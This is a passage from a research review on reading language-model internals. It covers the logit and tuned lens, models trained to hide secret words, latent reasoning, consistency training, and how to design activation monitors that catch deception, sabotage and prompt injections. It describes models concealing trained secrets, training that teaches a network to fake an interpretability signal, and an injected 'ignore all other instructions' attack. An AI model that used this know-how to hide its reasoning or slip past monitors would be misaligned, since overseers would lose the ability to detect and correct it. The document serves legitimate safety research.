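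Back-patching copies the state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and runs the model from there, giving it a second pass through some of its layers. Biran and colleagues suspected that models often fail because they find the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second step. Back-patching corrected some failures, which fits this explanation. But a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

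Back-patching also bears on whether layers share a code, because an early layer could hardly use a late layer's state if the two layers' codes were completely different.

The bridge is clearest at different layers in different questions and models, so *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies the tuned lens at every layer and pools the results. The plain logit lens can be enough in a small network. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it on a small recurrent model and shows the second relation fading and the answer emerging from layer 6 onwards.

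Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested a bridge entity more directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers approximated the model with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features and traced which features influenced which. In the trace, Dallas features influenced Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to influence Austin features. The trace also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

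Such a trace describes the approximation, and cross-layer transcoders can get the steps wrong, so the team intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model must therefore use the state to find the capital, at least in part. The team labelled these features by looking at texts that activate them, so the experiment does not show whether the logit lens would have produced "Texas".

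The same team found content that the model does not express until many words later. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" are active at the line break, before the second line begins. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, and adding one for "green", changed how the second line ended. The same change at any other token had no effect. A tuned lens would probably not reveal this plan, because at the line break it is trained to predict only the next word.

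These examples were chosen from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in about half of the poems.

### Words that a model withholds

A model that obeys an instruction not to say a word may still come close to saying it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the logit lens to track the probability of a forbidden word through a model's 28 layers. The probability stayed near zero until layer 21, then began to rise. It peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model disobeyed.

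In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about its own secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training data, so each model had to infer it from the hints it learned to imitate. In the model whose word was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability around layers 30–37. The researchers then applied the logit lens to layer 32 of every model, averaged the probabilities over each response, and ignored words that appeared in the response.

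| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is" after a few rounds | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |

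The logit lens revealed words that the models would not output. However, the hints in the models' responses revealed even more, so the output did indirectly contain the secret in this case. A model with a hidden goal might not produce such helpful hints.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) followed this up with two subtler secrets. One model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction written in Base64, which makes text look like random letters and digits, and never reveals what the instruction means. The other, based on Gemma 2 9B, answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without readings from a middle layer.

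On ordinary prompts, logit lens and sparse autoencoder readings improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original models, before they had learned any secrets, did not help, except with the Base64 instruction, which Llama could already partly decode. This control shows that the readings picked up the secrets and not just something in the prompts.

The readings helped less when someone asked for the secret directly, and hardly at all for the secret words. A model can refuse such a request without first recalling the secret, so there may be nothing to read. Failing to find a secret this way is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. Making the model continue a prepared confession worked better, with over 90% success for the gender and Base64 secrets.

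According to a footnote in the same work, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models in an earlier draft without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret in general and made the readings "unrealistically effective" for the secret words. The final version adds ten times as much unrelated chat. The figures in the table may be too high for the same reason, since those 20 models learned from conversations about their secret words.

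In both sets of experiments, reading a middle layer as if it were the final layer was enough to find a secret that the last layer then removed. Making the middle layers agree with the output would have removed the secret from them as well. A tuned lens could accidentally hide the secret from its readings if it were trained on the model's own conversations, because the secret word would never be the right prediction in that text.

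### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of this text with vectors that they feed back into themselves. One such model, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into six vectors. Suppose a team of 4 recruits 2 people, and each member then recruits 3 more. To find the team's final size, the model has to compute 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 × 3 = 18, then add the results to get 24, but it writes only the 24.

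In a version of CODI built on Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens shows the first of these intermediate values at the third vector and the second at the fifth. The model also uses these values, since replacing either vector with an average from problems with different intermediate values lowers its accuracy, but replacing it with an average from problems with the same values does not. *Scratchpad Thinking* also uses patching and finds that CODI alternates between steps that store numbers and steps that calculate with them.

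These vectors can be read surprisingly well in the final layer's terms. *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, a LessWrong post, found that tuned lenses trained on CODI's latent vectors did worse than those trained on ordinary text. This suggests that the vectors stay close to how the model represents words, perhaps because CODI learned from written reasoning. Other designs may be harder to read. Standard interpretability tools fail on the model examined in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*.

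*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested when an intermediate result affects a model's answer, using a task that updates a value three times in a row. The researchers paired problems that ended with the same input but had different values after the second update, then copied the state at one position from one problem to the other. Copying the state at the marker that starts the latent reasoning changed the answer to that of the source problem in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 71.5% at the second latent vector and only 0.5% at the fifth, by which point the model had already used the value.

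However, models do not always need their latent reasoning. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* found that Coconut, another latent reasoning model, reached 96.6% accuracy without any latent vectors because it had learned to get the answer straight from the question. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that Coconut and CODI can give the same answers to logic problems with or without their latent vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier work had taken for latent reasoning also appear in comparable models without recurrence, and even in untrained ones. A sensible-looking sequence of readouts is therefore not enough to show that a model reasons that way.

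### Readable but unused

The same problem exists in ordinary networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the image patches that contained the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count in those activations. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same patches, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

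*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and compared the features that contribute most to the probe's output with those that most affect the model's answer. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that were only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

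Halawi and colleagues argue that a logit lens reading is better evidence than a probe's reading, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction the model later uses to produce its output. That makes it more likely that the model uses the answer, but does not guarantee it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never ranks first.

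The objection is therefore stronger against some cases than others. It fails for Texas, the planned rhymes and the intermediate values in latent reasoning, because replacing that content changed the output in the expected way. It also fails for the overwritten answers in GPT-J, because removing the copying heads made the correct answer reach the output more often. The evidence is less direct for most of the two-hop questions, since back-patching shows that a second pass helps but not that the model uses the bridge. The evidence is weakest for the secret words, because the methods applied to those models' internals only read activations, except for adding random noise, which was largely ineffective.

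Information a model doesn't use can still explain a failure. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the last layer for cases where a model had picked the wrong value from its prompt. The probe found the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The model evidently still had the value, so a longer memory would not have fixed the error.

A concept can also be readable at many layers but affect the model much more at some than at others. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined a distinction between visual and linguistic content in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. A full probe could read the distinction at every layer. A probe limited to one fixed direction worked well only from layer 0 to layer 15, so the direction stayed the same for only part of the network.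 Pushing the activations along that direction was by far most clearly useful at layer 5, where it affected the model most.

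## Can a network be trained to keep its representations stable, and what does that cost?

Training a network for consistency changes its activations, unlike the global concept vector of He and colleagues, which leaves the network unchanged. Engineers developed most of these training methods to make models faster or smaller, so much of the evidence on readability is a by-product of that work.

### Making middle layers predict the output

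Ordinary training measures only the error of the last layer. Deep supervision attaches classifiers to earlier layers too and minimises

L = L_last + Σₗ αₗLₗ

where Lₗ is the error of layer l's classifier on the same task and αₗ is its weight. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) used such a loss on image classifiers, where the training signal can fade on its way back to the early layers. Each layer has its own classifier, so the method asks for the same information at every supervised layer but not for the same direction.

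Deep supervision can lower accuracy. According to *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020), accuracy in very deep image classifiers falls further when its extra classifiers are attached to earlier layers. An early layer then has to produce features that separate the classes immediately, instead of features that later layers could build on.

*Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021) examined an extreme version of this training, which divides a network into modules and trains each one using only the loss from its own classifier. A linear classifier could separate the early modules' features more easily than those of a normally trained network, so probing only the early layers would have made the locally trained network look better. But its final accuracy was lower, by more than 15% in the worst cases, because the early modules had discarded information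 about the class that the later ones needed.

LayerSkip goes further than deep supervision because all layers share one readout. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, wanted language models that could stop at a middle layer and so generate text faster. Their early-exit loss is

L = Σₗ wₗ · CE(LayerNorm(hₗ)W, next token)

where W is the unembedding, CE is the cross-entropy (the usual prediction error of a language model) and the weights wₗ grow with depth. This trains the logit lens's readout at every layer, so a word has to have the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. The recipe also skips layers at random during training.

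The researchers explicitly aimed to reduce change between layers. When a Llama model completed a piece of code, its prediction was "range" as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". The researchers wanted the model to use less computation on such reversals.

The table shows results for two models before and after further training with LayerSkip. Both have 32 layers, and the middle layer is the 16th. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

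| | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia, middle layer | 1,900 | 8.12 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia, last layer | 4.32 | 4.30 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| MMLU, middle layer | 38.9% | 40.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| MMLU, last layer | 46.0% | 43.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K, last layer | 14.3% | 12.2% | 54.2% | 45.0% |

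The middle layer went from nearly unreadable to a fair predictor of text. The last layer predicted Wikipedia as well as before but did worse on the exam and the maths problems, especially in the stronger model. The training loss may not be the only reason, since the "after" models had also trained on 52 billion or 419 billion more tokens and had layers skipped at random. Elhoushi and colleagues found more direct evidence that the loss can do harm. Applying it to every layer at every training step made the last layer less accurate, so they applied it to only some layers at a time.

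An early-exit loss requires a middle layer to use the same code as the output and to express the output's content in it. Training can also require the shared code without requiring that content. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) trains a model's latent vectors so that its output head decodes them into the successive steps of a written solution, which keeps the code the same while the content changes from step to step.

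### Using the same weights at every depth

A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times:

hₜ₊₁ = B(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the state after t passes and B is the block, which uses the same weights on every pass. The code can still change between passes, even though the same matrices read and write it each time. For example, if the block rotates the state by a quarter turn, the activation for "striped" goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) then outputs 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1, so it fails to detect the stripes after one pass and its output has the wrong sign after two.

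The code is certain to be stable once the state reaches a fixed point, where h = B(h), because further passes no longer change the state. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model, Huginn, without a loss that pushes it towards a fixed point. The states of some tokens converged, while others orbited or kept drifting in one direction.

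Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that such orbits are rare. They ran four looped models for 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping settled quickly, but Ouro never did. Even in the models that settled, each layer of the block had its own fixed point. For example, if four layers each rotated the state by a quarter turn, the state would return to its starting point after every pass, but reading the concept would still require a different probe after each layer.

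Readability also varies within a pass. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn simple arithmetic questions and read the state after each of the four layers in its loop. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", but they got digits when they first ran the same state through the two layers that normally follow the loop. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and running the state through those two later layers gave words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to work for both the next pass and the final layers.

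Sharing weights also does not guarantee that the output head can decode the representations from an earlier pass. Nanbeige-4.2-3B is a looped model that makes two passes and has no mechanism for stopping early. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that when the model was stopped after one pass, it produced degenerate text and its performance fell to zero.

One can build in more stability. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which a single number ρ controls how much of the old state carries over to the next pass:

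xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + Be + R(xₜ, e)

In this formula, e is the encoded input, B is now a matrix, and R is the non-linear part. The model adds e again on every pass. With ρ = 0.25, the model predicted text equally well when it ran for many more passes than in training. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether making the state settle helps or restricts reasoning.

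Sharing weights also affects what a model can do. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter design. The reasoning exercises in the table involve copying words and tracking variables, as in "a = 3, b = 8, c = a, d = b, c = ?".

| Model | Unique layers | Layers run | Prediction loss | Factual questions | Maths problems | Reasoning exercises |
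|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Standard | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Looped | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Looped in the middle only | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |
| Looped | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 15.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 |

Looping four layers is much better than running them once. With 12 layers, looping improves the reasoning exercises but makes text prediction and factual recall slightly worse, even though the number of parameters is the same. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) suggests a reason. Over 73% of next tokens were already correct after the first pass, so later passes mainly have to refine predictions, using the same weights that made them. The paper adds a small set of weights for the later passes, so the passes no longer share all their weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping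 Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off at 3 billion parameters. Its looped model predicted text worse than a standard one but solved more GSM8K problems. This lead nearly disappeared when the prompt included eight worked examples.

It is unclear whether looping makes answers readable earlier. On a variable-tracking task, accuracy measured with a tuned lens levelled off sooner in the standard 24-layer model than in the looped models. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, which tested small models on facts they had memorised from invented biographies. Looped models reached half of their final readability 23–65% of the way through, while standard models of the same width that ran the same number of layers reached it 81–88% of the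 way through.

### Tying concepts to fixed units

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These predict the class from a layer of human-defined concepts, and a typical loss is

L = L_class + λ Σⱼ L(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

where cⱼ is the correct label for concept j, ĉⱼ is the model's prediction and λ sets how much the concepts matter. This ties each concept to one unit in one layer and doesn't enforce any of the four kinds of cross-layer consistency. It is useful here because researchers have studied in detail what networks do when training assigns a meaning to a unit.

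The unit often comes to carry other information too, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the "striped" unit outputs 0.9 for tigers and 0.8 for zebras. Both values mean "striped", so the concept predictions look perfect, but the next layer can separate the two animals by checking whether the unit exceeds 0.85. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded a basketball team's name in its "young" unit to help it predict "male".

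*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested for leakage with data in which the concept labels contained no information about the class. A model that passed on its concept predictions as probabilities still classified accurately. When the researchers rounded the predictions to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level expected without leakage. The concept units must therefore have carried information about the class that the concepts themselves did not contain.

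Leakage also makes it harder to correct a model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that replacing a predicted concept with the true one can reduce accuracy, because the replacement removes the leaked information. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), setting every concept to its true value raised accuracy in three kinds of model but sharply lowered it in a fourth.

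Attempts to recover accuracy lost to a bottleneck can make leakage worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this criticism of concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a richer vector. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.098 for these models' leakage about the class, compared with 0.052 for ordinary bottlenecks. An energy-based design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score can mean that a network has bypassed its concepts.

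Concept whitening constrains a layer's axes and leaves the network free to use all of them. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, insert a module that transforms the activation a into

z = QS(a − μ)

where μ is the average activation, S makes the coordinates uncorrelated and equally variable, and Q is a rotation that points chosen axes at chosen concepts. They report that the module can go into any layer without reducing accuracy. A rotation discards no information, which may be part of the reason. If researchers used the module at several layers, "striped" could have the same axis at each of them while the features that activate it changed from simple textures to whole objects. But nothing forces the network to use the labelled axes, since the remaining ones are still available.

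### Whether the computation moves elsewhere

A consistency loss could train a network to do the same computation in a more legible form, or to keep its representations consistent only in the directions that the loss measures while doing the computation that matters in others. It may not be possible to tell which has happened from the loss alone.

In the reasoning network from the Mars example, the first two coordinates hold the scores of "Mars" and "red". Suppose we add a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores. An early-exit loss at the middle layer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the logit lens gives to "red".

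| Middle state | What the network has done | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Stored "Mars" in the output's code | 1.31 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Already looked up the colour | 0.31 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Stored "Mars" where the unembedding does not read it | 0.69 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Stored "Mars" there and guessed "red" because the text asks for a colour | 0.31 |

The original state has the highest loss, although it is the only one in which the logit lens shows the intermediate step. Moving "Mars" to where the lens doesn't detect it reduces the loss, and adding a guess reduces it as much as a real lookup does. More generally, training a network against an interpretability signal can make the signal less reliable, because the network may learn to produce the signal without the property it used to indicate.

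Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, ran into this problem with a different signal. To make a language model's units easy to read, Oskin penalised values far from 0 or 1. For a unit with value v, mean μ and variance var, the average penalty is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − var

The penalty is 0 both for a perfect detector that switches between 0 and 1 and for a unit that is always 0. Under a strong penalty, many units became constants that no longer responded to the input, and the model's quality collapsed. Setting a minimum variance for each unit solved this. In the resulting model, 78% of the quantities that the feed-forward layers combine were clear detectors that responded to context, and quality matched that of an ordinary model. The layers still did not share a common code, because reading what the units wrote in the middle layers required a tuned lens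 for each layer.

Massoli and colleagues provide the best evidence for the favourable outcome. They trained pairs of looped models to recall facts, one with a loss after only the last pass and the other with a loss after every pass. They measured how many bits better than random guessing a readout was. After one pass, the models trained only on the last pass scored between −94.1 and −1.2 with their own output head, which is worse than guessing. Those trained on every pass scored about 8.9, almost as high as after their last pass. After the last pass, the two versions' scores differed by less than 0.011 bits in all eight settings.

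The models trained on every pass seem to have retrieved the facts earlier rather than guessed. In the two settings where the researchers checked, states for people with the same answer also began to cluster sooner, a measure that doesn't depend on the output head. However, recalling a single fact involves no intermediate step that the loss could displace. Massoli and colleagues also gave each pass its own LayerNorm and trained only one model of each kind per setting.

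On a task with several steps, a model trained with a loss at every step learned a shortcut. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained looped models to judge whether two points in a network of links are connected. Each pass can carry information across only one link, so after one pass, a model that only follows links should score about 50% on points that are 12 links apart. A model trained only on its final answer scored 50.0% after one pass. A model trained to give the answer after every pass scored 65.4%, so its early answers must have been guesses based on some statistical pattern in the examples, rather than an intermediate step in following the links.

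Supervising every pass doesn't always do harm. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), models trained with a loss on all 16 passes solved 99.93% of a set of puzzles, while those trained with a loss on only the last pass solved 99.72%. The effect depends on the task, and accuracy alone doesn't show how a model reached its answer.

The April 2026 post *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* illustrates this last point. Its author trained small transformers to combine six symmetries of a triangle, such as rotations and reflections, where the order matters. A model can work out the running result step by step, using a table of 36 entries, or memorise all 46,656 sequences.

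Two eight-layer models both reached about 100% accuracy. The first was trained to predict every token from the start, including the randomly chosen symmetries. The second was trained to predict only the answer at first, and every token later. In the second model, the logit lens showed most of the intermediate results appearing in order between layers 1 and 5, and erasing the state at the layer where a result was needed generally ruined the answer. In the first model, the logit lens showed no intermediate result above chance. The answer began to appear by layer 3, too early for the model to have carried out six steps in sequence, and the same erasures did not ruin it.

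Extra prediction targets may therefore favour an algorithm that omits a step, not just hide the step. The model that had learned to work step by step kept doing so when it later had to predict every token, so it may be safer to add such targets late in training. Sharing weights between layers also made the step-by-step solution easier to learn. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports a similar advantage on another multi-step task, where standard models succeeded only with a lower learning rate or with supervision of their middle layers. The post's author warns that the results varied between runs and were sensitive to the choice of task. The post's experiments varied which tokens the model had to predict, not whether its layers had to agree.

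No experiment seems to have tested directly whether a consistency loss makes a computation more legible or moves it elsewhere. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) provides most of the design for such a test. It trains five pairs of looped models to follow eight links through a graph. The models in each pair start with the same weights and see the same data, but one is trained only on the final node, while the other is also trained on the node it should have reached after each pass. A third version could use a single readout for all passes and require it to give the final node every time. Comparing the three versions would separate the effect of fixing the code from the effect of fixing the content too.

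The test would then be to change only what the consistency loss measures. Massoli and colleagues did something similar in a looped model that follows chains of memorised facts, by replacing part of its state h with the corresponding part from another input:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P keeps only the directions that a probe uses to identify the current entity. Replacing them made the model switch to the answer implied by the other input in 79–99% of cases. From the second pass onwards, replacing random directions instead had this effect 68–82 percentage points less often. In the proposed experiment, P would keep the directions that the loss depends on. If replacing that part redirected the later steps, the network would be computing in those directions. If only replacing the rest of the state changed the answer, the computation would have moved there. Repeating the experiment with wider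 states would show whether spare dimensions make this move more likely.

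## Should a safety monitor read one shared representation or each layer's own?

Developers don't usually train models to keep their representations stable, so anyone building a monitor for an existing model has to decide which layers to read and how to combine the readings. The decision matters most for content that is readable in only some layers, such as the overwritten answers and concealed words in the middle layers.

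The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The easiest evidence to use is the text a model writes, including its reasoning, but this text may be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that the need for monitors that read activations has become more urgent.

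### How an activation monitor works

The simplest activation monitor is a probe with an alarm threshold. Developers fit the probe at a chosen layer, using transcripts in which a model does something harmful, such as sabotaging a task, and others in which it behaves normally. They then use other harmless transcripts to set the threshold high enough that false alarms are rare. Once the model is in use, the monitor computes its score from activations that the model produces anyway.

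*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, avoids betting on one layer. All four of its probe designs read the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. In a model with 80 layers, these would be layers 24, 34, 44, 54, 64 and 72. The simplest design gives each layer l its own linear score:

sₗ = wₗ · hₗ / κₗ + bₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream at that layer, wₗ and bₗ are the probe's weights and constant, and κₗ is the typical length of the layer's activations, measured on 512 training examples. Dividing by κₗ puts the layers on a similar scale. The six probes share one limit on the size of each training update, and without this scaling, a layer with much longer activations would use up most of it.

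The six probes also stop training at the same step, when their average loss on held-out transcripts is lowest. If one layer's probe is best after 200 steps and another's after 600, both may end up slightly worse than they could be. But each layer's probe has its own weights, so the design doesn't assume that deception has the same direction at every layer.

### Where in the network deception is readable

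Boxo and Yoo (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters generated the arguments, which concerned factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters and exceeded 90% on versions fine-tuned for reasoning.

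Accuracy also varied by layer. It was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. A monitor that read only an early layer would have been useless, and one that read only the last layer would have been slightly less accurate than one that read a middle layer. The late decline is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' observation that the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly prepare the next token.

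Boxo and Yoo then counted how many directions encode deception. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left. They found about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

Because so many directions are usable, the probes for two identical layers can still differ. Suppose both layers produce (1, 1) for deceptive text and (0, 0) for honest text. One layer's probe might have weights (1, 0) and the other's (0, 1). The probes are perpendicular, which looks like a complete change of code, yet each works perfectly on both layers. Applying one layer's probe to the other layer is therefore a better test of whether the layers share a code than comparing the probes' directions.

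It would be risky to assume that probes for other kinds of harm also peak in the middle layers. A probe trained on arguments about factual questions may detect that the model is defending something false, which is different from detecting that an agent intends to hide a mistake in its report. In image classifiers, too, Kim and colleagues found that the depth at which a probe works well depends on the concept.

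Picking the layer that scores best on a test set also overstates that layer's accuracy. If every layer's true accuracy is 80% and the test set has 100 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 30 layers and independent errors, the best one would score about 88% on average by luck. Errors at neighbouring layers are probably far from independent, so the real overstatement would be smaller. Developers should still choose the layer on one set of transcripts and measure its accuracy on another.

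### What pooling gains and loses

Suppose a monitor scores a transcript for deception at six layers and gets 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.4. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, a monitor that averages the scores raises no alarm, while one that checks each layer separately raises an alarm at the third and fourth layers.

The separate checks come at a price. If each layer wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts, and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the six layers flags a harmless transcript is

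1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.114

or about 11%. Out of 10,000 harmless transcripts, human reviewers would have to look at about 1,140 instead of 200.

A fair comparison keeps the overall false alarm rate the same. For that rate to stay at 2%, each of the six layers can flag only 0.34% of harmless transcripts. If the scores of harmless transcripts are normally distributed, each layer's threshold must rise from 2.05 to 2.71 standard deviations above their mean. The table shows how often different rules would then catch a deceptive transcript when deception raises the score at a single layer by 3 standard deviations, and when it raises the scores at all six layers by 1.5.

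| Alarm rule | Deception raises one layer by 3 | Deception raises all six layers by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen in advance | 83% if it is the right layer, 2% if not | 29% |
| Average of six layers | 20% | 95% |
| Any of six layers | 62% | 51% |
| Average or any layer, with 1% false alarms each | at least 53% | at least 91% |

Averaging works well for the widespread signal because the random errors partly cancel. The average of six independent scores varies 1/√6, or about 0.41, times as much as a single score. But averaging also divides a signal at a single layer by six, from 3 to 0.5, and the reduction in random error is too small to make up for that. The last rule splits the allowed false alarms between the two methods and comes fairly close to the better one in both cases, so it suits a developer who doesn't know which kind of signal to expect.

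These figures assume that errors at different layers are independent, which is unrealistic for a transformer because most of each layer's residual stream comes from the layer before. An unusual but harmless transcript may well raise the score at all six layers together. The combined false alarm rate would then be closer to 2% than to 11%, which favours checking each layer. Averaging would also help less. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the average would catch the widespread signal only 34% of the time, compared with 29% for a single layer.

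Correlated errors can even help a monitor that scores each layer separately. Suppose deception raises the third layer's score by 3 and leaves the second layer's unchanged. With a correlation of 0.8, subtracting the second layer's score from the third's cancels most of the shared error and reduces the standard deviation to √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63. The difference would catch over 99% of deceptive transcripts with 2% false alarms, compared with 83% for the third layer alone. On the widespread signal, however, the same subtraction would remove the evidence. A classifier that receives all six scores, rather than only their average, can learn when to add and when to subtract, as long as its training data include both kinds of case.

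### Using the path across layers to detect attacks

Sometimes the final answer and the average across layers both look normal, and only the way the readings change from layer to layer is unusual. For example, the probability of "yes" might rise through four layers as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on an ordinary prompt, but go 0.7, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on a manipulated one. Both sequences average 0.65 and end at 0.8.

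Belrose and colleagues tested whether such paths reveal prompt injections, which are instructions slipped into a model's input to change its behaviour. They gave Pythia 12B nine kinds of multiple-choice question, both with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they used the tuned lens to read the log probability of every answer. A question with four answers gives 144 numbers across the model's 36 layers, and together these describe the path of the prediction.

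Two standard outlier detectors were trained only on paths from normal prompts, so their training data contained no attacks. The local outlier factor checks whether a new path lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. The isolation forest checks how few random splits of the data are needed to separate the new path from the rest.

For comparison, Belrose and colleagues measured how far the full activation at one middle layer lies from normal activations, accounting for how much normal activations vary in each direction. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector scores a random manipulated prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for both lenses use the local outlier factor.

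| Task | Tuned lens path | Logit lens path | One middle layer | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
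| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

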